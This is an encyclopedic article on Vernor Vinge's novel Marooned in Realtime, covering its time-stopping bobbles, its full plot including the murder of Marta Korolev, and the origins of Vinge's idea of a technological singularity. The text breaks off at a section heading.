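# Marooned in Realtime: Vernor Vinge's novel of humanity's unexplained disappearance in a technological singularity

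## The novel, the stasis device and the empty Earth

*Marooned in Realtime* is a 1986 science fiction novel by Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American writer and professor at San Diego State University. It is a murder mystery set fifty million years from now, on an Earth with about 300 people left on it. The rest of humanity disappeared in the 23rd century. The 300 missed the event because they were inside spheres in which time had stopped, and they came out to find ruined cities and no witnesses. A detective among them solves the murder, but no one establishes why humanity disappeared. Vinge leans towards a technological singularity, a change driven by minds greater than human and beyond the understanding of anyone left behind. The rest of this section reveals the whole plot, including the murderer's identity.

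According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* entry, *Analog* serialized the story from May to August 1986, and Bluejay Books published the hardcover that September. Vinge ended the Bluejay edition with a one-page afterword. In an early review, *Put government in a museum*, Varga (1987) summarized the afterword as saying that Vinge expected some change in humanity that people cannot foresee but may live through.

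Two earlier stories lead up to the novel. *The Peace War*, which *Analog* and Bluejay both published in 1984, introduces the time-stopping sphere and a world dictatorship that uses it to rule. "The Ungoverned", a 1985 novella, is set in a Kansas with no government, where private companies keep the peace. The neighbouring state of New Mexico tries to invade, and Grossberg's *Smart self-defense in anarcho-capitalist society* calls the results unexpected. The novella's hero is also the detective in *Marooned in Realtime*. Doubleday collected the two novels as *Across Realtime* in 1986, and Baen Books added the novella in 1991. Locus notes that both novels were finalists for the Hugo, one of the main awards in science fiction. *Marooned in Realtime* won the Prometheus Award for libertarian science fiction in 1987.

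### How a bobble works

Vinge's characters call the sphere a bobble. In the history of the novels, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California invent it in 1997. The laboratory's administrators rename themselves the Peace Authority and take over the world by enclosing armies, missiles and whole cities in bobbles. According to *Bobbles* (Jeapes, 2008), everyone assumes at first that a bobble lasts forever and that the people inside suffocate. About fifty years later the early bobbles begin to burst, and the prisoners come out exactly as they went in.

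A generator projects a perfect sphere, called a bobble, around a volume of space, and the edge of the sphere cuts through whatever lies across it at that instant. In the novel, one bobble slices a robot bodyguard in half, and another takes a curved piece out of the detective's house. Nothing can then get in or out, not even light, so the surface reflects everything and looks like a flawless mirror. The bobble weighs as much as its contents. Time stands still inside, so a person who enters for a century comes out no older and with no sense of having waited.

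A bobble is therefore a one-way time machine. People can use it to skip years, but they can't go back to see what they missed. Vinge calls ordinary time, outside any bobble, "realtime". Someone marooned in realtime keeps living and ageing while everyone else jumps ahead. This happens to the murder victim, and Vinge dedicated the book to everyone who is marooned without hope of rescue.

The Peace Authority could not choose how long its bobbles lasted. Later generators let the user set the duration, from moments to ages, but only at the start, and nobody can end a bobble early. In the opening chapter of *Gestrandet in der Realzeit*, the German edition of the novel, Vinge (2018) writes that no force can reach the contents of a bobble or disturb its stability, not even in the heart of a star. The TV Tropes fan wiki page *Marooned in Realtime* also states that the duration is fixed at creation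 and cannot be changed.

The opening chapter shows at length that a bobble cannot be forced open. In 2048, as the Peace Authority fell, about a hundred of its people hid in a bobble under Cambodia, meaning to come out fifty years later and fight again. Someone made a mistake, and the jump was roughly a million times too long. The drifting continents dragged the bobble down forty kilometres, to the edge of the molten rock. It is due to burst within the next few thousand years, and when it does the magma will kill everyone inside. To save them, the leaders of the survivors set off hundred-megaton bombs in sequence, releasing more energy in a few seconds than all the wars in human history, and melt the crust above the bobble so that it can float up. In the passage on Worlds Without End's *Marooned in Realtime* page, the bobble sits unmarked in a lake of cooling lava, and in a century or two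 it will reflect green forest. The survivors can take the top off a mountain range but cannot open the bobble, so they have to put it somewhere safe and wait for it to burst.

These rules make a bobble useful as a prison that needs no guards, a weapon that removes enemies from the war, and a shield against anything up to a nuclear explosion, though the protection ends when the bobble bursts. The novel mentions one way to kill somebody who has taken refuge in a bobble, which is to throw it into the Sun and let it burst there. Jeapes lists peaceful uses from the years after the dictatorship. Farmers sow when they like and bobble the crop until the right weather arrives. Investors put down a small fortune and bobble themselves until interest has made it a large one. Space travellers get their ship into orbit, bobble it, and let nuclear explosions push it to its destination. Engineers seriously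 considered bomb-driven ships in the 1950s, in Project Orion, and one obvious worry was what the blasts would do to the crew. A bobbled crew feels nothing because no time passes inside the bobble.

Science fiction's stasis field, a region in which time stops, predates Vinge. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stasis Field* entry traces it to Robert Heinlein's *Beyond This Horizon* (1942) and credits Larry Niven, in *World of Ptavvs* (1966), with the argument that such a field would have to be impenetrable and perfectly reflective. Vinge gave the device to a whole society and asked who would still be around afterwards, and when. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, describes this as a way round the singularity, because splitting the world up in time lets Vinge still write about ordinary people.

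### Fifty million years of stragglers

By the late 21st century, anyone with a reason to skip ahead in time can do so. Some are curious about the next century, while the Dasgupta brothers go to collect compound interest. The president of New Mexico, whose state has declined into something like a theme park where tourists pay taxes and vote for fun, jumps five hundred years ahead with a group of followers. Others have no choice. Technological progress keeps accelerating through the 22nd century and into the 23rd.

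Every traveller whose bobble bursts after a certain date in the 23rd century finds a world without people. The Dasguptas find no banks, and the New Mexicans have only themselves to govern. The cities are in ruins, and the clues to what happened are sparse and ambiguous. Some of the travellers call the event the Extinction, but others reject that name because it assumes everyone died.

The travellers are scattered in time as well as place, because their bobbles burst on different dates. Those who want company have to bobble forward again to meet others. Several groups try to found settlements, but these die out because too few people have joined. Marta and Yelén Korolev, a couple from the late 22nd century, set out to gather everyone. They spend fifty million years doing so, most of it in stasis. They delay the final settlement until the bobble under Cambodia is due to burst, because they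 calculate that the colony would be too small to survive without the last hundred people inside it.

By then the map itself has changed. California has become an island. The Korolevs' town lies in the hills of an Indonesian massif above an inland sea, with web-fingered fishing monkeys on its beaches. They built their castle five hundred years before they needed it and left the rain and the moss to give it some age. The town has room for thousands. Optimists call it Second Chance and pessimists Last Chance, and in the opening chapter it holds fewer than two hundred people, which with the hundred under Cambodia makes the 300 of the publisher's synopsis. (Reviewers have gone higher: Varga has 500 and Jeapes about 600. The opening chapter does not bear either of them out.)

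Five of these people matter most:

- Wil Brierson is a policeman from the late 21st century whom a suspect bobbled for ten thousand years in the middle of an investigation, cutting him off from his wife and children for good.
- Marta Korolev plans the colony with Yelén, and is the murder victim.
- Yelén Korolev is Marta's partner, the more imperious of the two, and hires Brierson to find the killer.
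- Della Lu, once an agent of the Peace Authority, has lived some nine thousand years, most of them alone, exploring the galaxy.
- Tunç Blumenthal was the last of the survivors to enter stasis before humanity vanished.

People's power also depends on when they left. Low-techs such as Brierson brought the technology of the late 21st century. High-techs such as the Korolevs left later, with machines they control by thought, medicine that holds off old age and more firepower each than a 20th-century country had. Even among the high-techs, those who left a few years later have much better equipment.

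### Witnesses who saw nothing

Vinge left no witnesses to humanity's disappearance, because everyone who was present vanished. In Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009), the novelist Jo Walton writes that the only people who remained were those inside bobbles at the time. No light reached them and no time passed for them inside, so they could not have noticed anything. Della Lu also missed the event because she was away on a deep-space voyage.

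The survivors' existence is therefore no evidence for any particular cause of the disappearance. An enemy that killed everybody else could not have broken into a bobble, and a war or a plague would also have spared the people inside. If humanity instead turned into something else, people in stasis could not have taken part and would have come out unchanged. The survivors have to look for evidence elsewhere, in decaying ruins and in what each of them remembers from before.

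Each traveller can describe the world only up to the day of departure. Brierson's knowledge ends more than a century before the disappearance. The Korolevs know much more, and Blumenthal knows the most. He remembers people becoming brighter, more closely connected and more powerful as the date approached. Nobody in the novel can describe the interval between his last memory and the first traveller's sight of the ruins.

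The travellers' testimony is also weak because people who jump out of their own century are hardly a fair sample of it. The president of New Mexico complains in the opening chapter that the Korolevs have rescued cranks, pleasure travellers, criminals and victims, and he has a point. The travellers can only guess what the great majority, who saw no reason to leave, wanted in those last years.

### The singularity and the horizon

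Vinge's favoured explanation depends on the idea of a technological singularity. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance because its value goes to infinity, so the usual rules don't apply there. Vinge uses "technological singularity" to mean the point at which minds greater than human begin to drive progress. These might be artificial minds or human minds enhanced by technology. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay better known as "The Coming Technological Singularity", sets out the reasoning seven years after the novel. It argues that greater minds would make progress faster and would create still greater minds in still less time.

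Jeapes describes the singularity as the point where the lines on the graph of progress shoot off and what happens becomes unknowable, which is how people often explain it. In Vinge's version, events are out of reach because of the kind of mind at work, since speed alone would not make them unknowable. A historian who arrived late could catch up on a very fast century by reading about it, but after the singularity might have all the records and be unable to follow them. In a line that readers have posted on Goodreads' *Marooned in Realtime Quotes*, the novel describes the event as "a place where extrapolation breaks down" and where the new models required are beyond the survivors' intelligence.

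A black hole's event horizon is the boundary within which gravity is so strong that nothing, including light, can escape, so an observer outside receives no information from inside. Vinge's horizon is a limit of understanding and has no location in space. Ordinary humans can watch the world approach it and reason about the approach, but their reasoning does not apply beyond it. Someone whose own mind grew along with the rest might understand the other side, but the minds of the travellers in the bobbles did not grow.

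Vinge's characters argue over whether a singularity, war or hostile aliens caused the disappearance, and none of them ever proves a case, so it is easy to overstate how firmly the novel endorses the singularity. Kirkus Reviews (1986) called the disappearance the "Singularity" a few weeks before the book came out, and Walton writes that everyone disappeared in one, as if that were settled. The TV Tropes contributors more carefully treat the singularity as one theory among several, the one the story makes likeliest, and add that the truth may be unknowable.

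Brierson investigates two mysteries and questions the same handful of high-techs about both. One is the death of Marta Korolev. While the colony jumped ahead to wait for the bobble under Cambodia, somebody tampered with the controls so that she stayed outside, and she lived alone on the empty Earth for forty years until she died. The other is the disappearance of the human race. He solves only the murder. Marta kept a diary during her years alone, and her killer is still in the town. The travellers can find no account of the disappearance by anyone who went through it, and Brierson cannot question whoever or whatever was responsible.

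## How Vinge came to a future he could not write, 1960s to 1985

Vinge first tried to write about a mind greater than human in 1962, in his last year of high school, and twenty years later he was still looking for a way to do it. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalls what he wanted from science fiction as a boy: interstellar or at least interplanetary empires, supercomputers, artificial intelligence and effective immortality. He reasoned that people owe their technology to their intelligence, and wondered what would happen if they used technology to increase intelligence.

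### A chimpanzee in place of a man

Vinge chose intelligence amplification, raising human intelligence by linking people closely to computers, over the more familiar idea of a separate artificial mind. He supposed that memory was only the retrieval of information, which hardware could do. He planned a story about the first man whose mind was linked directly to a computer. He knew nothing technical about computers, and later thought this was perhaps fortunate, because otherwise he might have written about punch cards.

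The scientists in his plot would try the device on chimpanzees before they tried it on the hero. Vinge described the plot to his younger sister, who said it sounded pretty dull apart from the chimpanzee. He agreed. The chimpanzee's story had an obvious ending, and he thought that once it had made him famous he could write the important one, with the human hero. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, also liked the chimpanzee and bought the story, which appeared there as "Bookworm, Run!" in March 1966. *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge* (Vinge, 1993) gives its length as 14,000 words and lists one earlier published story, "Apartness", from June 1965.

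The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, lives in a secret laboratory in the tunnels under northern Michigan. Scientists have linked his brain to an advanced optical computer some distance away. To program that computer, they had to connect it to Files Central, a machine that holds everything the United States government knows, along with the Library of Congress, and the connection was accidentally left open. In the long extract that Vinge's publisher released, Files Central's daily output climbs over a few weeks from ten billion bits to a hundred trillion, and the general in charge realizes that Norman has taken in all of it. Norman thinks they will kill him for it and runs away, but he gets so far from his computer that he loses the link and becomes an ordinary animal again. The Americans resolve never to try the experiment on a human being, since such a person might conquer the world. Then they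 learn that the Soviet Union has done the same to a dog and plans to enhance one of its leaders next.

So the story stops just where the amplified human would come in. Vinge could write Norman, the chimpanzee, because Norman is no smarter than Vinge. Olson, in *Singularity*, a survey of Vinge's career, notes that the experiment has only raised Norman's intelligence to human level, and that Norman really wants to read. One of the scientists puts his emotional maturity at that of a nine-year-old. He has every secret code in the country in his head but panics when he calls up the wrong file, and he stalls a light aircraft moments after takeoff even though he knows its manual by heart.

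Norman gains a vast amount of information, but his reasoning hardly improves. The Alexandrian, a review site, nonetheless treats the story as the first appearance of the singularity in Vinge's work, because someone who can suddenly recall everything on record has undergone an explosive growth of knowledge. The same review is more convincing when it says that Vinge gave his hero limitations so that Vinge could avoid depicting what nobody could comprehend. Most earlier stories about joining people to machines did not raise this problem. According to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), their writers either gave the cyborg a stronger body or had it worry about whether it was still human, whereas Vinge tried to imagine what it would be like to think better.

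### Campbell's rejection

Vinge eventually wrote the story with the human hero, and Campbell turned it down. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a blog essay, places this after "Bookworm, Run!" and quotes Campbell's note: "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The essay takes Campbell to have meant that human beings lack the intellectual tools to understand someone of superhuman intelligence, and infers that they could not understand a society of such people either. The inference about a society is the essay's own, and it is the part relevant to *Marooned in Realtime*, in which a whole civilization may have become superhumanly intelligent.

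Writers routinely invent characters who are cleverer than they are. A crime novelist chooses the murderer before the detective finds him, and can spend a week on a deduction that the detective makes in a second. These tricks give a character more time or information than the author had at any one moment. They can't produce a thought that no human can have, so if the hero is supposed to have such thoughts, the author can't write them.

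Vinge came to see this as a problem with the future as well as with one character. In a remark that Leggiere (1998), in *True Names...And Other Dangers*, reproduces from Vinge's 1987 story collection of that name, he wrote that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and "found myself precipitated over an abyss". He had begun with an ordinary method of science fiction, which is to take a trend and carry it forward, and it had led him somewhere the method did not work. The same thing happens, he added, whenever writers consider creating intelligences greater than their own. (The 2024 tribute dates the remark to four decades after the story. If it was in the 1987 book, it came about twenty-five years after.)

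He kept returning to the subject indirectly. The heroine of his first novel, *Grimm's World* (1969), has an intelligence unprecedented on her planet, but the planet is primitive, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes her as a misfit there. The novella *True Names*, which Vinge wrote in 1979 and published in 1981, goes further. Its hackers meet in a shared virtual world, and the mind of one of them, Mr. Slippery, expands enormously. Vinge describes what is left of the man as "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". This conveys the scale of the change from the remaining man's perspective, without showing what the expanded mind thinks. In the 1987 collection, Vinge stated the general rule that the best a writer could do was to creep up on the singularity and "hang ten on its edge". To hang ten is to surf with all ten toes over the front of the board.

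### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge found the word "singularity" for this unknowable future in 1982, at a conference on artificial intelligence. He was on a panel with other science fiction writers, including Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, was also at the conference. Some thirty years later, in Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled saying that human-level artificial intelligence would shake the world, and that whatever happened after superhuman intelligence would be fundamentally unintelligible.

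Vinge liked to explain the difference with a thought experiment. Suppose a time machine brought Mark Twain into the 21st century. Somebody could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. People could understand even the unexpected consequences of past inventions once they saw them. Vinge argued that with minds greater than human in charge, people would be as unable to understand the world as the goldfish.

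Twain could not have predicted the internet in 1900, but Vinge's thought experiment depends only on whether he could have followed an explanation of it afterwards. The example doesn't prove that a superhuman mind would be as far beyond a human as a human is beyond a goldfish. Vinge's comparison assumes a gap that large. Like Twain, a human who met such a mind would have language and could ask questions, so some of the explanation might get through.

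Vinge also reported that a friend in robotics accepted everything he had said except the word "unintelligible". The friend said the future would be perfectly intelligible to anyone riding the curve of increasing intelligence, and that he intended to ride it. Vinge agreed that this was true for people who had amplified their own minds, but maintained that the future would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me". He called amplification the most attractive route to the singularity in many ways, because humans would take part directly. It was also the subject of the story he had planned at school.

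During the panel, he thought this was a little like a black hole, because general relativity allows an outside observer to get only a few types of information from one. He thought the term "technological singularity" was his only contribution that day that made a special difference, since ideas about superhuman machines went back at least to the 1950s, and the notion that people would not understand them "was probably lurking out there too". The evidence for the 1982 date is his own memory, though the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus* in which he gave the same year. The earliest printed use in that entry is from Vinge's January 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, and the editors are still asking for earlier examples.

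### Von Neumann and Good

Vinge recalled in *Locus* that he looked for precursors to his idea when NASA invited him to give the talk that became his 1993 essay. He found two that mattered, and each had part of the idea.

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to design some of the first electronic computers, died in 1957. In an obituary, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation they had had about the ever-faster progress of technology. It seemed to them to be approaching some "essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam's account contains both Vinge's word and the idea of a limit to what anyone can know about the future, but Vinge told *Locus* that it was still "not quite the same thing". In von Neumann's version the situation is unknowable because technology becomes so advanced, whereas in Vinge's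 the fundamental reason is that technology has created something smarter than human.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, causing what Good called an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. In the 1993 essay, Vinge credits him with capturing the essence of the runaway.

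Good's argument explains how minds might surpass human intelligence, but it is mainly about what the machine could do for people and whether they could control it. Von Neumann's remark is about the limit, which it attributes to the speed of progress. Vinge combined the two, arguing that the explosion leads to the limit because the minds doing the thinking by then are smarter than humans are now. When an interviewer for Prometheus (1999), the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, described the singularity as progress that transforms human beings until nobody can tell meaningful stories about them, Vinge agreed and said the "crux" of his own version was that "either we or something we make is a good deal smarter than we are".

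Faster progress alone would only require a novelist to invent more gadgets and history. If the problem is a greater-than-human mind, more invention doesn't help, and the writer has to prevent that mind from arising in the story or keep the characters away from it.

### One nuclear war, as required

Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls the *Omni* piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". It is only about 900 words long. He predicted in it that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. (At the centre of a black hole the equations of physics give no answer. His later comparison with the little information that gets out of one belongs to the event horizon. He used both images for the same limit.)

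Vinge wrote that the singularity already troubled a number of science fiction writers because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. Anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead "needs a nuclear war in between", so that the world would still be intelligible. If progress leads to minds that nobody can write about, a writer who wants human characters in the far future has to interrupt progress, and a catastrophe is the most believable way to do it.

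Ten years later, in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, he described the same predicament as science fiction writers experienced it. He wrote that those who tried hardest to be realistic had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. Galactic empires had once seemed possible only for beings beyond humanity, and now, "sadly", even interplanetary ones did. He had wanted to read about such empires as a boy.

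*The Peace War* began its run in *Analog* in May 1984, sixteen months after the *Omni* piece. Its plot closely matches the rule, whether Vinge built the plot to fit or took the rule from a plot he already had in mind. When the Peace Authority turns its bobbles on the world's armed forces in 1997, the war that follows is brief because the bobbles cut the armies off from their commanders and from each other. Plagues follow. The Authority outlaws technological progress to protect its monopoly of the bobble, and most of the world goes back to something like the 19th century. When the main story opens in 2048, the computers that might have surpassed their makers decades earlier do not exist, so Vinge can write about farmers, thieves and soldiers.

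The dictatorship holds the world back more than the war does. Vinge needed it because a war alone would not delay progress for long, at least on the view he gave Lightspeed much later. He said that civilization would recover from a collapse surprisingly fast, because survivors would know that technology was possible, which their distant ancestors had not known, and the ruins of the cities would be richer than most natural ore. He had come to agree with the novelist David Weber that, if any people survived at all, parts of the Earth would be back at the technology of 1800 to 1900 within one human lifetime. The Peace Authority keeps the world from recovering for fifty-one years because it has a weapon that nobody can resist and a motive for using it.

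Even so, rebels called the Tinkers keep working in secret, and their devices go well beyond what the Authority permits. One of the original inventors of the bobble also opposes the Authority. He builds a better bobble generator and, with the help of a young thief who is a mathematical genius, leads an attack on the Authority's power supply. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* counts the novel among Vinge's stories of enhanced thinking because people and machines cooperate in it. The process that the Authority has been suppressing therefore helps to bring the Authority down, and from 2048 on that process continues unsuppressed.

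Vinge had used several of these elements before. "The Peddler's Apprentice" (1975), which he wrote with Joan D. Vinge, his wife at the time, follows a trader who travels into the future in a stasis field and comes out from time to time to sell one civilization's goods to the next. On the visit the story describes, he finds a world government that keeps most people at subsistence level to prevent change, and he wrecks the computer network it uses to rule. *The Peace War* also has a field that stops time and a government that holds back progress, but there the government controls the field.

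*Vinge's Road to the Singularity* dismisses *The Peace War* as a mediocre post-disaster adventure story with nothing memorable in it except the bobble. That judgement is a matter of taste, but it overlooks what the plot does for the sequel. The *Omni* rule applies to stories set more than a century ahead, and 2048 was only sixty-five years away, so *The Peace War* hardly needed a catastrophe to stay within it. *Marooned in Realtime* did need one, because its characters remember the 21st and 22nd centuries and humanity disappears in the 23rd, more than two hundred years after the *Omni* piece. The fifty-one lost years don't cover the whole difference, though a world that had to rebuild from horses and candles would lose a good many more.

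### The detective and the stateless society

"The Ungoverned", the novella about a Kansas without a government, came out in 1985 in the third volume of the anthology series *Far Frontiers*. It takes place after the Peace Authority has fallen. One of the companies that sell protection has kept the name Michigan State Police, and another calls itself Al's Protection Racket. Wil Brierson works for the Michigan State Police and has to deal with an invading army from New Mexico.

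Vinge told Prometheus that this society came from libertarian ideas. He had grown up among liberal academics and met articulate libertarians only around 1980. For about six months, their ideas preoccupied him as perhaps nothing else ever had. Central among them was *The Machinery of Freedom* by the economist David Friedman, which argues that competing private firms could supply police, courts and law, a system called anarcho-capitalism. Vinge had already written about a society without rulers in "Conquest by Default" (1968), in which aliens break up any organization that grows too powerful. He admitted that the umpires who kept this going were "magic" and that he had thought the arrangement implausible even at the time, whereas he found Friedman's model coherent.

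It also made the plot difficult. He wanted action, but he believed that a working society of this kind would be sedate, with much less shooting than his own. So he had a nation-state invade. The ungoverned repel the invasion through their private companies and through individuals who defend what is theirs. He did not claim that the system would work everywhere, and thought it much more likely to last in peaceful surroundings, among people with advanced technology and enough wealth that they were not at the edge of death every day.

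The ungoverned lands matter to the history of the singularity because nobody there has a monopoly of force. The Peace Authority had one, which let it hold back the whole world. In Kansas nobody can ban a line of research, so growth resumes. The Alexandrian sees a single argument running through the three works, that sufficiently advanced technology breaks down central authority. In *The Peace War* an authority clings to power by suppressing technology, "The Ungoverned" shows a society in rapid transition, and by *Marooned in Realtime* one person can be an entire economy. The argument is plausible within the stories, though Vinge favours it by making his one surviving state both aggressive and incompetent.

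Brierson does the same job in the novel as before. He investigates for whoever pays his company and was never an officer of any state, so when Yelén Korolev hires him to find a murderer on an Earth with no courts and hardly any people, she is asking for the kind of work he did in Michigan. His old opponents, the New Mexicans, also return.

Vinge's catastrophe had postponed the greater minds, but it could not delay them any longer. The Authority was gone and companies in the ungoverned lands were free to build whatever they could sell, so a story set a century or two after Brierson's time would again reach the future he could not write about. He could have delayed it with another war. Instead he wrote a sequel set fifty million years later, which was the first example he gave when he told Lightspeed that he had made something of a career of writing strange sequels.

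## The settlement, the murder and Marta Korolev's diary

Marta and Yelén Korolev want the survivors they have gathered to rebuild an industrial civilization that can grow to reach its own technological singularity. Most of the plan is Marta's. In *Naufragio en el tiempo real*, the Spanish translation of the novel (Vinge, 1986), Yelén explains that Marta worked it all out before the couple left the 22nd century. Marta could see that people and technology were heading for some sort of singularity in the 23rd, and she wanted to help whoever got lost in time. Yelén is an engineer and makes the unpopular decisions. Marta was a project director and is good at getting people who dislike each other to work together. Her murder deprives the settlement of the partner who is harder to replace.

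### Three hundred people

The Korolevs depend on machines they cannot replace. High-techs use autons, self-directing machines that build, guard, fly and fight, for nearly everything. Marta describes what the high-techs brought with them as the best camping equipment of their time. It can make any consumer product from Brierson's century, but it can't make new autons. The autons would last for hundreds of years if they served only their owners, but supporting a whole town will wear them out in less than a century. By then the low-techs will need to be running farms, mines and factories at about the level of the 20th or 21st century, and to have had a great many children.

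Marta explains this to Brierson by comparing it to a dangerous sport from his own day, in which people flew small jet-propelled craft. If the engine died at twenty thousand metres, the pilot's only hope was to dive, because the engine might relight above the speed of sound. If it didn't, he crashed. Marta says civilization's engine has already gone out. The survivors are still comfortable, but they are falling, and they have a few decades to relight it.

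A very small population also loses genetic diversity. The calculation that follows is an illustration and does not come from the novel. Geneticists can measure diversity as the chance that two copies of a gene, picked at random from a population, are different. N people carry 2N copies of each gene. Two copies picked from the next generation have one chance in 2N of descending from the very same copy in the parents' generation, and then they are identical, unless one has mutated. Each generation therefore keeps a fraction 1 − 1/(2N) of the diversity before it, and after t generations the fraction left is

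(1 − 1/(2N))^t

Here N is the effective breeding population, which is usually well below the headcount because some people have no children and others have many.

| Effective breeding population | Diversity left after 10 generations | Diversity left after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 60.6% |

Over ten generations, or two to three centuries, doubling the breeding population from 50 to 100 cuts the loss of genetic diversity from 9.6% to 4.9%. That helps, but it would hardly decide whether a colony survives. The gap becomes serious only if the population stays small for a very long time. The hundred people under Cambodia would also raise the headcount by about half rather than double it, so the real gain would be smaller than in the table. Marta's argument from labour is stronger, because a town of two hundred could lose the people it needs to run a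 factory long before inbreeding did it much harm.

### Enemies who need each other

The hundred people are the last of the Peace Authority, known as Peacers. Steve Fraley, the president of New Mexico, wants to leave them where they are. He holds the Authority responsible for the war of 1997 and the plagues that killed billions of people afterwards, and he says that in 2048 it was ready to kill millions more. Yelén replies that this group entered stasis before there was decent medical care, so there may well be none of the original criminals among them. She considers their bombs toys. Fraley has more than a hundred followers, over half the town, and he leads them out of the meeting in protest. Marta advises him to sit down, and moments later the shock wave from Yelén's explosions knocks him off his feet.

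Brierson asks Marta whether she has also rescued the man who bobbled him, and she admits that she has. The Korolevs have given the man a new face and name, so Brierson may be living a few doors away from him without knowing it. They have also warned the man what will happen if he tries anything else. Marta won't say who he is, because the colony needs everyone and old crimes no longer mean anything.

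Low-techs resent the high-techs, who live in castles above the town and make all the decisions. After the Cambodian explosions, ash buries the streets. The Korolevs announce that the whole colony will soon jump ahead, and the low-techs spend two days shovelling ash from around their houses so that centuries of rain can wash it away while they are in stasis. Tammy Robinson, a high-tech who looks seventeen, floats by in a clean white dress. She invites them to a party and mentions that her parents' robots could finish the job. One of the Dasgupta brothers throws down his shovel and jumps on it. Marta later tells Brierson that making people do this work was stupid and arrogant.

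The Robinsons, the only family with children, have spent their lives hopping through time to watch the Earth change, and they hope the low-techs will join them. At the party Don Robinson, the father, shows a film made from satellite pictures on a globe four metres across. It runs at a million years a minute and then at five million, and Australia slides north into Indonesia to the recorded noise of countless earthquakes. Don proposes a colony that would come out of stasis for one month in every million years. Later, as the Sun aged, it would move into space and take longer and longer jumps. His daughter Tammy compares life in a single era to spending one's whole life in a house at the bottom of a valley. She is ninety, but has deliberately kept her mind young.

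Marta leaves the film in tears of rage. She and Yelén had given the Robinsons designs for factories, and now that the Korolevs have gathered everyone in one place, Robinson is trying to lure them away. Brierson thinks she worries too much. He tells her that for most low-techs, only weeks have passed since they left their own century, and they want to stop somewhere and rebuild. He advises her to come down from her castle and talk to people, especially Fraley. Marta jokes that the Korolevs hate the Robinsons, the New Mexicans hate the Peacers, and nearly everyone hates the Korolevs.

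When the Peacers emerge, the inequality becomes more permanent. Yelén hands out thousands of tons of equipment, along with farms, factories and mines, to people chosen for their skills. Many low-techs are delighted. The Dasguptas get two truckloads of communications gear and immediately trade it for a thousand-hectare estate. But Yelén gives nobody weapons, aircraft, bobble generators, autons or medical equipment. The Peacers and the New Mexicans loathe each other, but they unite in complaining that she offers only the illusion of freedom. They are right about who holds the power, though Yelén also has a reason to keep weapons from two groups that might well use them on each other.

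### How to murder someone with a timetable

The Korolevs planned to wait for the Peacers in three-month steps. On the night of the party, once everybody was indoors, the Korolevs' machines would bobble every building in the settlement. After three months the bobbles would burst, and sensors would take a few microseconds to check whether the Peacers' bobble was still there. If it was, the machines would bobble everyone again. Even if this went on for a hundred thousand years, the people inside would experience only about a second.

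Yelén later works out that a saboteur used her outside communication links to reach the scheduling programs, which were less secure than they should have been. The saboteur removed Marta from the final check of who was inside and lengthened the first jump from three months to a hundred years. All the other high-techs had agreed to follow the Korolevs' schedule, so they went into stasis for a century too, and the difference was too small to set off their own alarms.

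Marta was walking home in the moonlight behind a floating guard robot she called Fred. Fred gave no warning before an enormous mirror appeared where the castle steps had been. The robot, cut in half, fell to the ground at the mirror's edge, and Marta saw her own reflection in front of her.

Brierson wonders why anyone who could get past Marta's protection didn't simply kill her. Della Lu explains that the Korolevs' defence programs would have recognized an attempt on her life. They allowed a longer jump and allowed Marta to stay out of stasis because neither change was dangerous alone, and they didn't detect that the combination was lethal. Brierson then asks why the killer didn't stay behind for a few minutes and arrange an accident. Lu answers that the records would have shown it, because the Korolev system controlled everyone's jump that night. The killer might have left an unlisted robot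 outside, but to falsify the records he would have needed to infiltrate the system deeply, which she thinks unlikely. Brierson replies that, in his experience, computer experts always call some reasonable request impossible.

### Forty years

The killer left Marta with only the clothes she was wearing. She had no doctor, no machines and no one to talk to, but she had practised survival as a sport. In the Robinsons' rubbish she found a dozen diamond blades from a cutting machine, too blunt for their original use but still sharp enough to split a hair, and she fitted them with wooden handles. She trapped animals and lived in a wing of the castle that lay outside the bobble. She expected the others to look out after ninety days, so she built a frame in front of the bobble and painted a call for help on it in letters three metres high. On the ninetieth day she sat beside it, watching her reflection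 in the bobble's surface, but nothing happened then or on the hundred and eightieth day.

She then planned for a lifetime. Her body was biologically twenty-five, and she guessed that it might last another seventy-five years without medical care. Korolev equipment in other places might be checking more often, so when she was sure that the interval was longer than three months, she walked 2,500 kilometres around the Inland Sea to the Peacers' bobble. On the glassy plain around it she spent decades building a line, several metres high and tens of kilometres long, that cast a shadow visible from space. Monitors near the Moon's orbit detected the line and eventually sent a robot to investigate, but it arrived a few years too late to save her. She had survived for forty years.

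### The famous detective

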